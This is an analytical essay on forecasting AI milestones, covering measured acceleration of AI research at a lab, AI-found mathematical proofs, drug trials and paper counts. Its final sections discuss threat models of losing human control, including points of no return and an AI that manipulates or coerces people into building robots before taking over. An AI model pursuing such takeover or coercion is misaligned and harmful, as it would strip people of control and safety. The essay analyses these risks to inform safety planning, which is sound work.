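Most of the new evidence came from METR, which assessed Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026 with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

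METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and said it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, it got 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes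 its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do.

It matters a lot which figure is right. If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration to 1.9 times the old pace, AI alone has raised the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72,

which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. Even Kokotajlo's August forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. With METR's lower figure of 1.4, the same calculation gives 1.32. That would hardly have been a surprise, since the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed progress up by 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI).

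Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that the company redacted most of the evidence the assessors found most informative. Anthropic's reason, that the details could help other developers move faster, is plausible, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. Still, readers have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust. METR also admits that much of the redacted evidence could support more than one interpretation.

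The assessment doesn't show that AI can already do the research alone. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press story, quotes METR's view that AI can't yet make very significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Researchers at Anthropic did report "signs of life". METR also warned that the acceleration might not extend beyond work that a computer can grade to messier tasks.

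### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps.

1. Progress comes partly from better algorithms and partly from more computing power for training. If the second part grows no faster than before, the first has to more than double its pace. When the two used to contribute equally, say one unit a year each, total progress doubles from 2 to 4 only if algorithms go from 1 to 3. Cotra's range is two to three times.
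2. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour. Going two to three times as fast therefore takes 2² to 3², or four to nine times, as much labour.
3. The easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, so after some months the uplift has to be higher still. Cotra's rough guess is ten.

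She says this last number is very uncertain, but it is close to the uplift of about 12 that Anthropic's staff were informally reporting. An uplift of ten is more like letting each researcher do ten days of work for every day that passes for everyone else than like giving each researcher nine new assistants, who would get in one another's way.

The result is sensitive to METR's estimate. If progress is only 1.4 times as fast, algorithmic progress in the example has to become 1.8 times as fast, and the required labour uplift falls to 1.8² ≈ 3.2, before allowing for the easy ideas running out.

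Cotra's figure helps to explain why the forecasts moved so far. In the August model, a coding uplift of 10 would leave log₂(19/9) = 1.1 doublings before AC, or between five and six months. In November, Lifland and colleagues used several other methods to forecast SAR. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027, and extending the uplift that staff reported gave mid-2028. In the simulated futures from their full model where AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026, the median date for SAR was February 2027.

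The agreement between these methods is weaker support than it seems because most of their inputs come from one company. Keeping only futures that the model had considered very unlikely is also risky, since the surprise may mean that the model is wrong. The paper acknowledges this risk, reports a search for the mistake that reached no strong conclusions, and warns that it was published quickly and may contain errors.

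### A threshold that the company judges itself

Anthropic has its own milestone for the automation of research. According to Cotra, its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains the company's safety rules, sets two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to be progressing twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, and not to growth in computing power or other inputs.

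At that pace, a year brings two years of progress. This is easier to measure than AC, since Anthropic can compare benchmark scores with past ones and doesn't have to imagine how it would perform after laying off staff. But a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes the threshold, so the public benchmark data can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. "Observes or expects" also covers two events, which could be many months apart.

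In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had greatly sped up research but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version hedged more. In that version, Anthropic's best guess was a speed-up of slightly under 2x, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that the true figure could plausibly be above 2x. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied 1.97x. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the threshold.

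On 6 November, Cotra, who works at METR but hadn't seen the redacted evidence, concluded that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. The company had said earlier that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

A forecasting question about this threshold could therefore have different answers depending on whether it relies on outside assessors or on the company. A company's own announcement is easy to check, but under a rule that says "observes or expects" it may reflect only managers' expectations, which can change. A question about the acceleration itself should specify an independent assessor and a fixed baseline period.

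### Rating the work task by task

Another approach is to break AI research into tasks and record how much of each one AI does. Epoch AI has listed more than sixty tasks in six categories and rated each from 0 to 5. Pistillo and colleagues describe the scale as running from no AI involvement (0) to full autonomy (5). At level 3, "AI collaborates", AI does large chunks of the work under close direction, while people make the decisions and combine the pieces. At level 4, "AI leads", AI does most of the task from a general request, while people supervise it, correct it and approve the result.

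Using ratings by its own models, Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or above, and AI wasn't fully autonomous in any part the company measured.

Extending this trend from only two data points can give very different dates. If the share starts at 1% and keeps rising by 25 percentage points every six months, AI will lead 90% of the work in about November 2027. If the share instead follows an S-shaped curve, in which the odds keep growing by the same factor, it will reach 90% in January 2027. The economics writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extended Anthropic's figures and got an intermediate result, with AI leading the company's research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation possible by the end of that year.

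An average can also hide the most important development. Suppose a company has four lines of research with four tasks each, and AI leads four of the sixteen tasks, or 25%. If it leads one task in each line, people still take part in every line. The average is the same if AI leads all four tasks in a single line, but it may then already be running that line from start to finish. Pistillo and colleagues therefore want companies to report levels for each category of task and to flag any line of research in which AI leads every task.

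Chan and colleagues suggest other measures, such as how researchers spend their time and what share of the research budget goes to computing rather than salaries. Outsiders could estimate a few of these, including the number of researchers, from public sources. No single measure is reliable. For example, a company might keep hiring researchers after AI has taken over most of their old work, because checking the AI's work is so valuable.

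### Does faster coding lead to breakthroughs?

The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that automating coding would automate AI research. Researchers also have to decide which experiments to run, notice which conceptual problems matter and sometimes invent a new kind of system. Ord accepts that AI may be able to improve existing methods by trial and error. But he thinks the field has also depended on rare ideas, such as building intelligence out of networks of simple units, and in July 2026 he saw no evidence that AI could produce ideas like that. Even if it could, he thinks progress might level off as the problems get harder. He considers runaway improvement credible but less likely than not.

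Ord's objection is a good reason not to treat AC as a substitute for SAR, because an AI could write all of a company's code and still need people to tell it what to try. The objection is weaker against SAR itself, because no company would prefer AI researchers to the world's best human ones if only the humans had good ideas. The remaining dispute is about when SAR will arrive, and if Ord is right, it could be long after AC.

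One reply is that AI is getting better at choosing experiments, an ability often called research taste. Pistillo and colleagues cite several reports of this, including Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* (October 2026), which compares the research taste of AI systems and human experts.

In one Anthropic project, AI agents reportedly designed every experiment, and people contributed little except the direction of the research. This is evidence against the view that AI can only write the code, but not against Ord's point about rare ideas, since a well-designed experiment can still test somebody else's idea.

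Another reply is that AI can greatly speed up research without having deep ideas. If METR is right, it has already done so at Anthropic, where people still supply the most important ideas. Faster experiments might even produce breakthroughs more often. If one in a thousand odd ideas turns out to be important, a team that can test ten times as many will find the important ones ten times as fast, provided that people or AI can come up with enough odd ideas to test.

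Davidson, who wasn't answering Ord, thinks METR's assessment clearly shows that full automation of AI research is closer than he had believed, but he is much less sure that progress would then keep accelerating. Extra labour has roughly doubled the pace of progress without a lack of computing power holding it back, which rules out the strictest view of that bottleneck. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress later. Some new algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case even clever AI researchers would have to wait for more chips.

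These disagreements affect the later dates more than the earlier ones. Someone who shares Ord's doubts could accept the August forecast for AC and still put SAR a decade later. A forecast of AC alone would not show this disagreement, so forecasters should give dates for both.

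## Should forecasts target scientific discoveries?

AI research is only one science, and many people care more about when AI will speed up the others, such as medicine and physics. A forecast could target one famous result, such as a proof of a well-known conjecture, or a lasting rise in the rate of discovery. A famous result is much easier to date, but it may be weak evidence about the rate. In 2026 AI settled some of the best-known problems in mathematics, while the most advanced drug from generative AI was only entering its final trials.

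### Prizes and rediscoveries

In 2016 Hiroaki Kitano, a biologist who runs Sony AI, issued the Nobel Turing Challenge, which asks researchers to build an AI that could make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize (*Will AI Ever Win Its Own Nobel?*, Scientific American). He wants the system to do its research autonomously and to win a Nobel by 2050.

Anyone can check who won a Nobel Prize, but the date of the award is a poor guide to the date of the discovery, because committees often wait decades. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* adds that bias and subjectivity affect their choices. The prize also goes to people rather than AI systems. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 chemistry prize for AlphaFold, an AI that predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold wouldn't meet Kitano's standard, since people chose the problem and built the system to solve it,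 but someone could still argue that AI had already won.

In Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, Hassabis suggests testing an AI by training it only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he argues that AI must go beyond proving conjectures and produce groundbreaking ones itself.

This "Einstein test" has a known answer, so testers could score it without waiting decades. But a system that would make an excellent scientist today might fail it, because far less text survives from before 1911 than current models learn from. A weaker system might pass because it had help that is easy to overlook. In 1907 Einstein published the idea that led to general relativity, which is that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable. Training text that stops in 1911 therefore includes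 his starting point. The testers also know the answer and could give it away through their questions.

### A forecast that came true early

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for solving each. By 2025 mathematicians had solved one. In August and September of that year, 277 experts in the LEAP survey forecast how likely AI was to "solve or substantially assist in solving a Millennium Prize Problem" by the end of 2027, 2030 and 2040 (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

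| Deadline | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| End of 2030 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| End of 2040 | 30% | 60% | 81% |

Murphy and colleagues say the institute running the survey would judge "substantially assist" by a vote of five mathematicians who specialise in the solved problem. At least three would have to agree that AI's part was "original, important, and likely could not have been produced without the AI".

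On 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, OpenAI published a solution to one of the problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem asks whether a flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a counterexample in which a vortex spirals inwards and speeds up without limit in a finite time, while the outside force on the fluid stays smooth and the fluid's energy stays finite. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. Translating it into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and verifying it took another 17 hours.

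According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), OpenAI had tried its AI on all the open Millennium problems. "We didn't expect it to solve any," OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said.

The survey's experts would have been surprised too. If the median expert's 10% was spread evenly over the 27.5 months to the end of 2027, the chance of a solution in the first 12 months was

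1 − 0.9^(12/27.5) = 4.5%.

One such surprise doesn't discredit a panel. But on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven problems.

Even so, the 2027 question could still resolve to "no". A "yes" requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI found a solution or substantially helped somebody find one. The institute wrote in its *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) that the problem had "apparently been settled", and in December it still referred to "claims". TVP World reported that the institute's rules require publication, at least two years of scrutiny and broad acceptance among mathematicians before it considers awarding a prize. The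 survey question doesn't require a prize, but its organisers may wait for the institute's final verdict, which can't come before the autumn of 2028.

Several of the more sceptical respondents cited the two-year rule as a reason for their low numbers. They were partly forecasting how fast the Clay Institute works, so their answers are a poor measure of what they expected from AI.

The problem's wording also caused an argument. Scientific American noted that OpenAI had solved the problem as written, but that its proof needs an outside force, and many experts imagine the problem without one. About ten weeks later, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University answered that objection with a heavily AI-assisted proof that needs no outside force, which Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026) discusses.

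### Who deserves the credit?

In September, the night before OpenAI's announcement, Buckmaster and Alpöge published solutions to several related problems, including one about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. They had worked together privately for about a year, with help from several companies' AI models, including OpenAI's.

Both teams relied heavily on work by two Spanish mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The pair had worked out how to combine infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that blows up. Their method needed an outside force too irregular to satisfy the prize conditions, and the remaining problem was to make that force smooth.

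OpenAI began its effort on 1 September, after hearing a rumour that it later connected to Buckmaster and Alpöge. Buckmaster had put the pair's drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He said he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on those sessions and got no answer, but he stressed that he was making no accusation. OpenAI says its researchers and agents saw none of the pair's work before publication. It said anonymised data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but it couldn't rule this out. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that OpenAI also says Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced the model. OpenAI recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with an outside force and doesn't intend to claim the Clay prize.

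The dispute barely affects the answer to LEAP's question, because on every account AI did much of the work. It matters more for what forecasters can infer about AI's originality. If the model had learned something from the drafts, its proof would be weaker evidence that AI can overcome such an obstacle by itself. Even if it hadn't, people had supplied the overall strategy.

Some LEAP respondents had doubted that AI could solve a Millennium problem without deep new concepts. One wrote that AI could apply known techniques, but only to get results top mathematicians would find very easy. The claim about easy results now looks wrong. The Navier–Stokes proof is a weaker test of whether AI is limited to known techniques, since it followed a known strategy.

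The credit dispute also exposes a gap in the voting rule, which doesn't specify how much time people would have had to solve the problem without AI. Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta that it would have been nice if he and Córdoba had solved it themselves. If they would have succeeded by 2035, a mathematician on the panel could reasonably vote that the solution needed AI, because AI saved nine years, or that it didn't, because people would have solved the problem anyway.

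A stricter question at Metaculus (2024) requires that an AI solve a Millennium problem while "operating independently" and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the proof. In June 2026, its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. It's debatable whether OpenAI's agents were independent, because staff chose the problems, moved agents to Navier–Stokes after an early success with the Euler equations, and used Codex to pass the best ideas from one group of agents to another.

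### What can one discovery show?

A milestone like HLMI has to wait for the last task that machines learn to do. "AI solves a Millennium problem" has the opposite bias, because it arrives with the first success. If tᵢ is the year in which AI solves problem i, the milestone's date is

T(first) = min tᵢ.

Suppose each of the six open problems had an independent 10% chance of falling to AI by a certain date. The chance that at least one would fall is

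1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%.

With a list of thirty such problems, it would be 96%. A longer list makes the milestone arrive earlier without making AI any better at science. The first success also tends to come where conditions are unusually favourable. In this case, people had nearly solved the problem, a computer could check the answer, and a company was willing to spend millions of dollars on computing.

The proof was still good evidence about progress in mathematics. Quanta reports that language models had been producing new results in many areas of the field since the start of the summer, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed within eleven weeks. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that the pace of mathematical discovery had jumped, but only by considering those other results too.

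### Automating the whole process

The best-known milestone for the rate of discovery is PASTA, a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement". Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI that can automate essentially all the human activities needed to speed up science and technology. It could be a collection of systems, some writing papers or designing experiments while others look for errors or manage the work. Karnofsky chose this target partly to avoid arguments about general intelligence, since PASTA could be narrower than AGI and still transform the world.

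His reasoning has four steps:

1. Progress depends on how many minds are working on new ideas, and the human population grows slowly.
2. Computers already help scientists, but people still do some essential steps, so the supply of people limits the pace.
3. If AI could do every step, its owners could add researchers by copying it.
4. Some of the copies would find cheaper ways to make more copies, which would have more ideas, and so on.

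The argument depends heavily on the word "every". If AI instantly did 95% of a research project and left the other 5% to people, the project would go at most 20 times as fast. That would be an enormous change, but the number of scientists would still limit progress.

The definition also doesn't specify how much faster science has to become. Automation might rise from 90% to 99% of the work over many years without any sudden acceleration. Karnofsky expects full automation to bring much faster progress than ever before, though he concedes that this isn't self-evident. In 2021, he gave something like PASTA a bit more than a 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about 50% by 2060. A forecaster who shares his definition but not his expectation of much faster progress should give separate dates for the automation and the acceleration.

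Even PASTA couldn't make every discovery quickly. It would replace the people who design and run a clinical trial, but the trial would still need patients and time to see whether they recovered.

### Proofs and medicines

Mathematics is probably the science where AI can raise the rate of discovery fastest. Lean can check a proof in hours, though Quanta points out that people still have to confirm that it checked the statement mathematicians wanted to prove. The Clay Institute also wants people to understand the proofs, and expects the route to understanding the Riemann proof to be "arduous". But other mathematicians can start building on a correct result straight away.

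Drugs take much longer to check. On 9 September 2026, the day after OpenAI announced its proof, Insilico Medicine dosed the first patient in a Phase 3 trial of rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring that the company found with AI. In *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3...* (September 2026), the company calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if everything goes well.

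That is a normal pace. In the figures Murphy and colleagues gave their forecasters, which covered trials between 2011 and 2020, a successful drug took 10.5 years on average from the start of Phase I to approval.

| Stage | Average time |
|---|---|
| Phase I | 2.3 years |
| Phase II | 3.6 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years |
| Review and approval | 1.3 years |

Suppose finding a drug worth testing took four of the 14.5 years needed to bring a new drug to patients. If AI made that step instantaneous, the total would fall to 10.5 years, and a new drug would reach patients only 1.4 times as fast.

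AI could also help by finding drugs that fail less often. In early data, 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs got through Phase I, compared with roughly 40–65% historically. But only 24 of them had completed that phase, and about 40% succeeded in Phase II, which is no better than usual. If we assume the historical success rate of 58% in Phase III, the chance of getting through all three phases is

0.85 × 0.40 × 0.58 = 20%.

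With a Phase I success rate of 50%, it would be 12%. A rise from 12% to 20% would be a real benefit, but much smaller than the change mathematicians saw in 2026.

Long trials delay a rise in the rate of discovery but don't necessarily limit its size. The US regulator approved 50 new drugs in 2024. If each drug spends 10.5 years in trials and review, that pace requires about 50 × 10.5 = 525 drugs that will eventually be approved to be in the process at any one time. Approving 500 drugs a year without shortening the trials would require about 5,250, plus all the candidates that will fail and enough patients to test them all. The extra approvals would start about a decade after the extra discoveries.

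The median forecast among LEAP's experts was that AI-discovered drugs would make up 5% of sales of recently approved American drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. Superforecasters predicted 45% for 2040. But sales are an imperfect measure of discovery, because one very popular drug could dominate the total while cures for twenty rare diseases might hardly affect it.

### Why counting papers doesn't work

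Counting papers is convenient but may overstate growth in the rate of discovery. The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers before journals review them, received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, roughly twice as many as two years earlier. arXiv reported in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (October 2026) that its moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". On 1 October it limited each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap response to AI.

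If the share of papers with an important result halved while the total doubled, the number of important results stayed the same and scientists had more papers to read. The real change could have been better or worse than that, and the count doesn't show which. The author cap also makes later figures harder to compare with earlier ones, because a drop could reflect the new rule. Researchers can get around the cap by having different co-authors submit. Submissions still rose to 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (November 2026).

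A different problem with counting papers that mention AI is that the count could fall even as AI becomes indispensable. LEAP asked what share of papers in physics, materials science and medicine would mention AI methods in their abstracts by 2030. Experts expected about 30%, up from around 3% in 2022. Some respondents gave lower figures because they thought AI would become as ordinary as computers and researchers would stop mentioning it.

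### Measuring the rate of discovery

A better measure is the time from a hypothesis to a confirmed result, but it depends on which starting date is chosen. For Navier–Stokes, the time is 92 years if counted from 1934, when Jean Leray's work raised the question. It is about five years if counted from 2021, when Martínez-Zoroa set out the new approach in his doctoral dissertation, and four days if counted from 1 September 2026, when OpenAI launched its agents.

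Averages of these times can also mislead. In 2030, every confirmed hypothesis from 2026 will have taken about four years or less, because the slower ones won't have been confirmed yet. It's safer to register hypotheses when scientists propose them, then record what share they have confirmed or refuted after five years. Forecasters could then fairly compare the hypotheses of 2020 with those of 2026. Scientists could still raise this share by proposing easier hypotheses, so somebody would also have to judge whether the results mattered.

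The OECD notes that scientists have no universally accepted criteria for judging how original or relevant a discovery is. Panels could partly get around this by comparing results in pairs, without being told the year of each. They would have to judge every result at the same age, say two years after publication, because an older result has had more time to prove useful. Forecasters could then count only the results that beat a fixed set of examples from before AI.

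Forecasters could also choose a fixed list of open problems in each field and count how many of them scientists solve each year. The Millennium list is a small example, with one solution in its first 25 years and two more in the autumn of 2026. Those counts probably overstate the change in mathematics as a whole, because AI companies target famous problems. A list drawn at random from the questions that specialists are working on would be more representative.

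Access to the models matters too. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) celebrates the proof but expresses concern that outsiders can't use the model behind it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. If they decide they can't, a company might make spectacular discoveries while most scientists work at their old pace. A random list would reveal this gap better than a famous one.

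A forecasting question could ask when scientists in a given field will solve problems from such a list at three times the rate of the 2010s, for three years in a row. Requiring three years would prevent a burst of easy solutions from counting as a lasting rise. But nobody could confirm the milestone until three years after the rise began, which is too late to serve as a warning.

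## Should forecasts target loss of human control, even if it is hard to define?

People trying to prevent humans from losing control of AI need to know the last date on which safety research or a new law could still make a difference. A milestone that nobody can confirm until three years later is of little use to them. Several forecasters therefore first identify the decision a forecast should inform, then choose the milestone. This leads them to events that matter a great deal but are hard to define.

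### The point of no return

Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over* (2020) applies this reasoning to career planning. Someone who expects AI to seize power in 2040 might think that ten years of training, starting in 2028, leaves two years to spare. But the chance to prevent the takeover could disappear by 2035. Kokotajlo calls that earlier date the point of no return, when people working to reduce AI risk lose most of their ability to do so. He gives three examples:

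- A company has built a superhuman AI agent but keeps it contained. Nobody knows how to make such agents safe, rivals will soon release their own, and there isn't time to convince them of the danger.
- Many weaker AI systems earn so much money that politicians won't slow AI down or keep it out of positions of power, while safety research falls further behind.
- AI can do little except persuade people, but it has made politics so tribal that governments can't take the risk seriously.

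Only the first example requires superhuman AI. In the last one, the point of no return could come while AI was still far from HLMI or TED-AI, so a forecast of either would give no warning.

One reader of *The date of AI Takeover* objected that a point of no return exists only relative to what people might do about the problem. A falling ball speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second. If your net can stop a ball moving at up to 19.6 metres per second, you have two seconds to use it, or four if it can handle twice that speed. Similarly, researchers who need five years to develop a safety method run out of time long before a government that can order a shutdown within a week.

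Kokotajlo agreed, but said that his definition already referred to a particular "we" and to the influence that group has now. The critic still thought it misleading to give a date, because influence declines gradually and for many reasons. Kokotajlo's essay allows for a gradual loss, but the date then depends heavily on how "most" is interpreted. If a group loses a fifth of its remaining influence every year, half is gone after about three years and 90% after about ten. A usable forecast therefore has to specify the group, the action it might take and how large a loss of influence counts.

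Some writers also distinguish a hard point of no return, when AI can stop people from switching it off, from a soft one, when people could switch it off but no longer want to. A country might reach the soft one first, for example because its economy and army depend on AI. But the political will to switch AI off can return, which would mean the country had not passed a point of no return. Observers might be unable to tell for years whether it had.

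### An AI population that needs no humans

In January 2026, Cotra proposed an event that is easier to picture, the arrival of a self-sufficient AI population. As she describes it in Planned Obsolescence, this population includes the AI systems and all the machinery they depend on, and it could keep making more copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra studies whether AI could take over the world, and this target is directly connected to the worst case, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would destroy itself too.

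Self-sufficiency requires AI to do three increasingly difficult things:

1. It has to keep itself running. Robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power supply, the chips and the buildings that house them.
2. It has to make more copies. At first it could do this by making its software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build data centres and power stations.
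3. It has to keep growing until it reaches physical limits. This means finding new energy sources and raw materials as the old ones run out, coping with its own pollution, and preparing for dangers such as geomagnetic storms. Cotra thinks this would eventually require science far beyond ours.

AI could have all the necessary skills and still fail the test if it had not been deployed widely enough. If people were still running the power stations by hand when they died, there might be too few robots to take over before the electricity failed. Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as an advantage. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once AI had the necessary abilities. Her argument is that the industry likes new technology, is not heavily regulated, and could take over the work of suppliers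 that automate too slowly. This is more convincing for chip design than for mines and power grids, where governments have more say.

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty years. His median is fifty years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee trace much of this difference to robots.

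Lee's caution comes from writing about machines that work in the physical world. Six years before the debate, he saw sidewalk delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company that makes them has grown a lot since then, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He thinks humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands and are too expensive to repair. Even after somebody builds a good prototype, he expects that producing 100 million to a billion affordable, reliable robots will take ten to twenty years. Cotra thinks the robots' main weakness is their brains, which better AI could fix.

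They also disagree about how many robots AI would need. Cotra talks of "millions of bodies", while Lee's figure is 100 million. If companies built 10,000 humanoid robots this year, production doubled annually and no robot wore out, there would be about five million robots after nine years, which fits Cotra's ten-year forecast, but reaching 100 million would take fourteen years. If the robots broke down after a week, a possibility Lee raises, even the smaller number would take much longer.

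Another obstacle is knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error. She also thinks superintelligent AI might not need ordinary robots, because it might design tiny machines that copy themselves.

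In Planned Obsolescence's *hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra reports that by early March, AI's progress on long software tasks had made one of her January predictions look too conservative. This is only a weak reason to take her dates seriously, because software can improve much faster than factories.

### Takeover could come first

Cotra warns against waiting for self-sufficiency before putting safeguards in place. AI might take over the world while it still needs people for important physical work, which it could manipulate or force them to do. For example, it could have them build the robots that later replace them. Self-sufficiency is therefore a better target for forecasting human extinction than for forecasting loss of control.

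In the debate with Lee, she calls self-sufficiency "a pretty late milestone" and suggests also tracking how many people AI still needs. She guesses that tens of millions of people now keep the AI population going. If that number fell to a few thousand, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough for a takeover. Lee doubts that the number will fall so low before robots can do everything. He thinks AI would need tens of millions of people even if it directed them through cameras and earpieces, because somebody has to be at each mine or telephone pole when a machine gets stuck.

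Self-sufficiency may also be hard to recognise. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research and robots are common, but people still do odd jobs throughout the industry. Nobody would know whether AI could sustain itself without them, and the only conclusive test would be to remove them.

In a later issue of Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a more advanced stage, when removing people would make AI production faster or cheaper. She thinks AI could by then easily take over the world if it tried. Forecasters can therefore treat this stage as the latest point at which takeover becomes possible, though it could become possible years earlier.

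### Ord's hikers

Toby Ord accepts that the target is vague. In *Broad timelines*, published in March 2026, he chooses the point at which AI is capable enough to bring about dramatic changes to civilisation. He offers three examples of what this could mean:

- AI could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, meaning that it pursued goals its developers didn't intend.
- AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable.
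- AI has doubled the global rate of technological progress.

Ord chose this threshold because most plans should pay off before AI reaches it, and reaching it is likely to disrupt those that don't. Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, describes it as the deadline for alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. Ord's median forecast for reaching the threshold is 2038, and the middle 80% of his forecast runs from about three to a hundred years away.

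Even this broad forecast can inform a decision. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time, which reduces the book's expected value by about 20%. If the book would otherwise do ten times as much good as a shorter project, that reduction hardly affects the choice, and moving the threshold by a year wouldn't change it much either.

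Ord defends vague concepts by imagining hikers who see a mountain rising through a layer of cloud. As they climb, a faint haze gradually thickens into mist. They can't say exactly when they entered the cloud, but at some point they are certainly in it, and later they are certainly above it. The idea of a cloud was still useful when they planned the route, because they knew to bring ropes for the mist and cameras for the view from above. For Ord, AGI is the cloud and superintelligence is the clear air above it. Both concepts become less useful as we get close to them, and he thinks it is already debatable whether we have entered the cloud.

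The comparison works better for distant milestones than for near ones. Suppose two definitions of a milestone would be met two years apart. Switching from the earlier to the later lengthens a twelve-year wait by a sixth, but it doubles a two-year wait. Cotra says a change of definition can easily double or triple the median for people who expect powerful AI within a few years. These forecasters therefore need a more precise definition than Ord does.

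### A relevant target or a precise one?

A reader commenting under Ord's essay objected that his three examples are vague and differ significantly from one another. The reader didn't know how anyone would determine that AI "could take over", and expected people to argue about it for years, as they have about AGI. The reader also didn't know what would make somebody "permanently unemployable" rather than just unemployed, and wanted milestones that people could measure and agree on.

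Ord conceded that the examples are vague and could happen at different times. But he couldn't find a precise definition that would serve his purpose, which is to learn the deadline for solving alignment or pausing AI development. If he forecast the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, he would also need to forecast how that date relates to the deadline. And he would have to spend time on the hardest 1% of those jobs, which have little to do with the danger.

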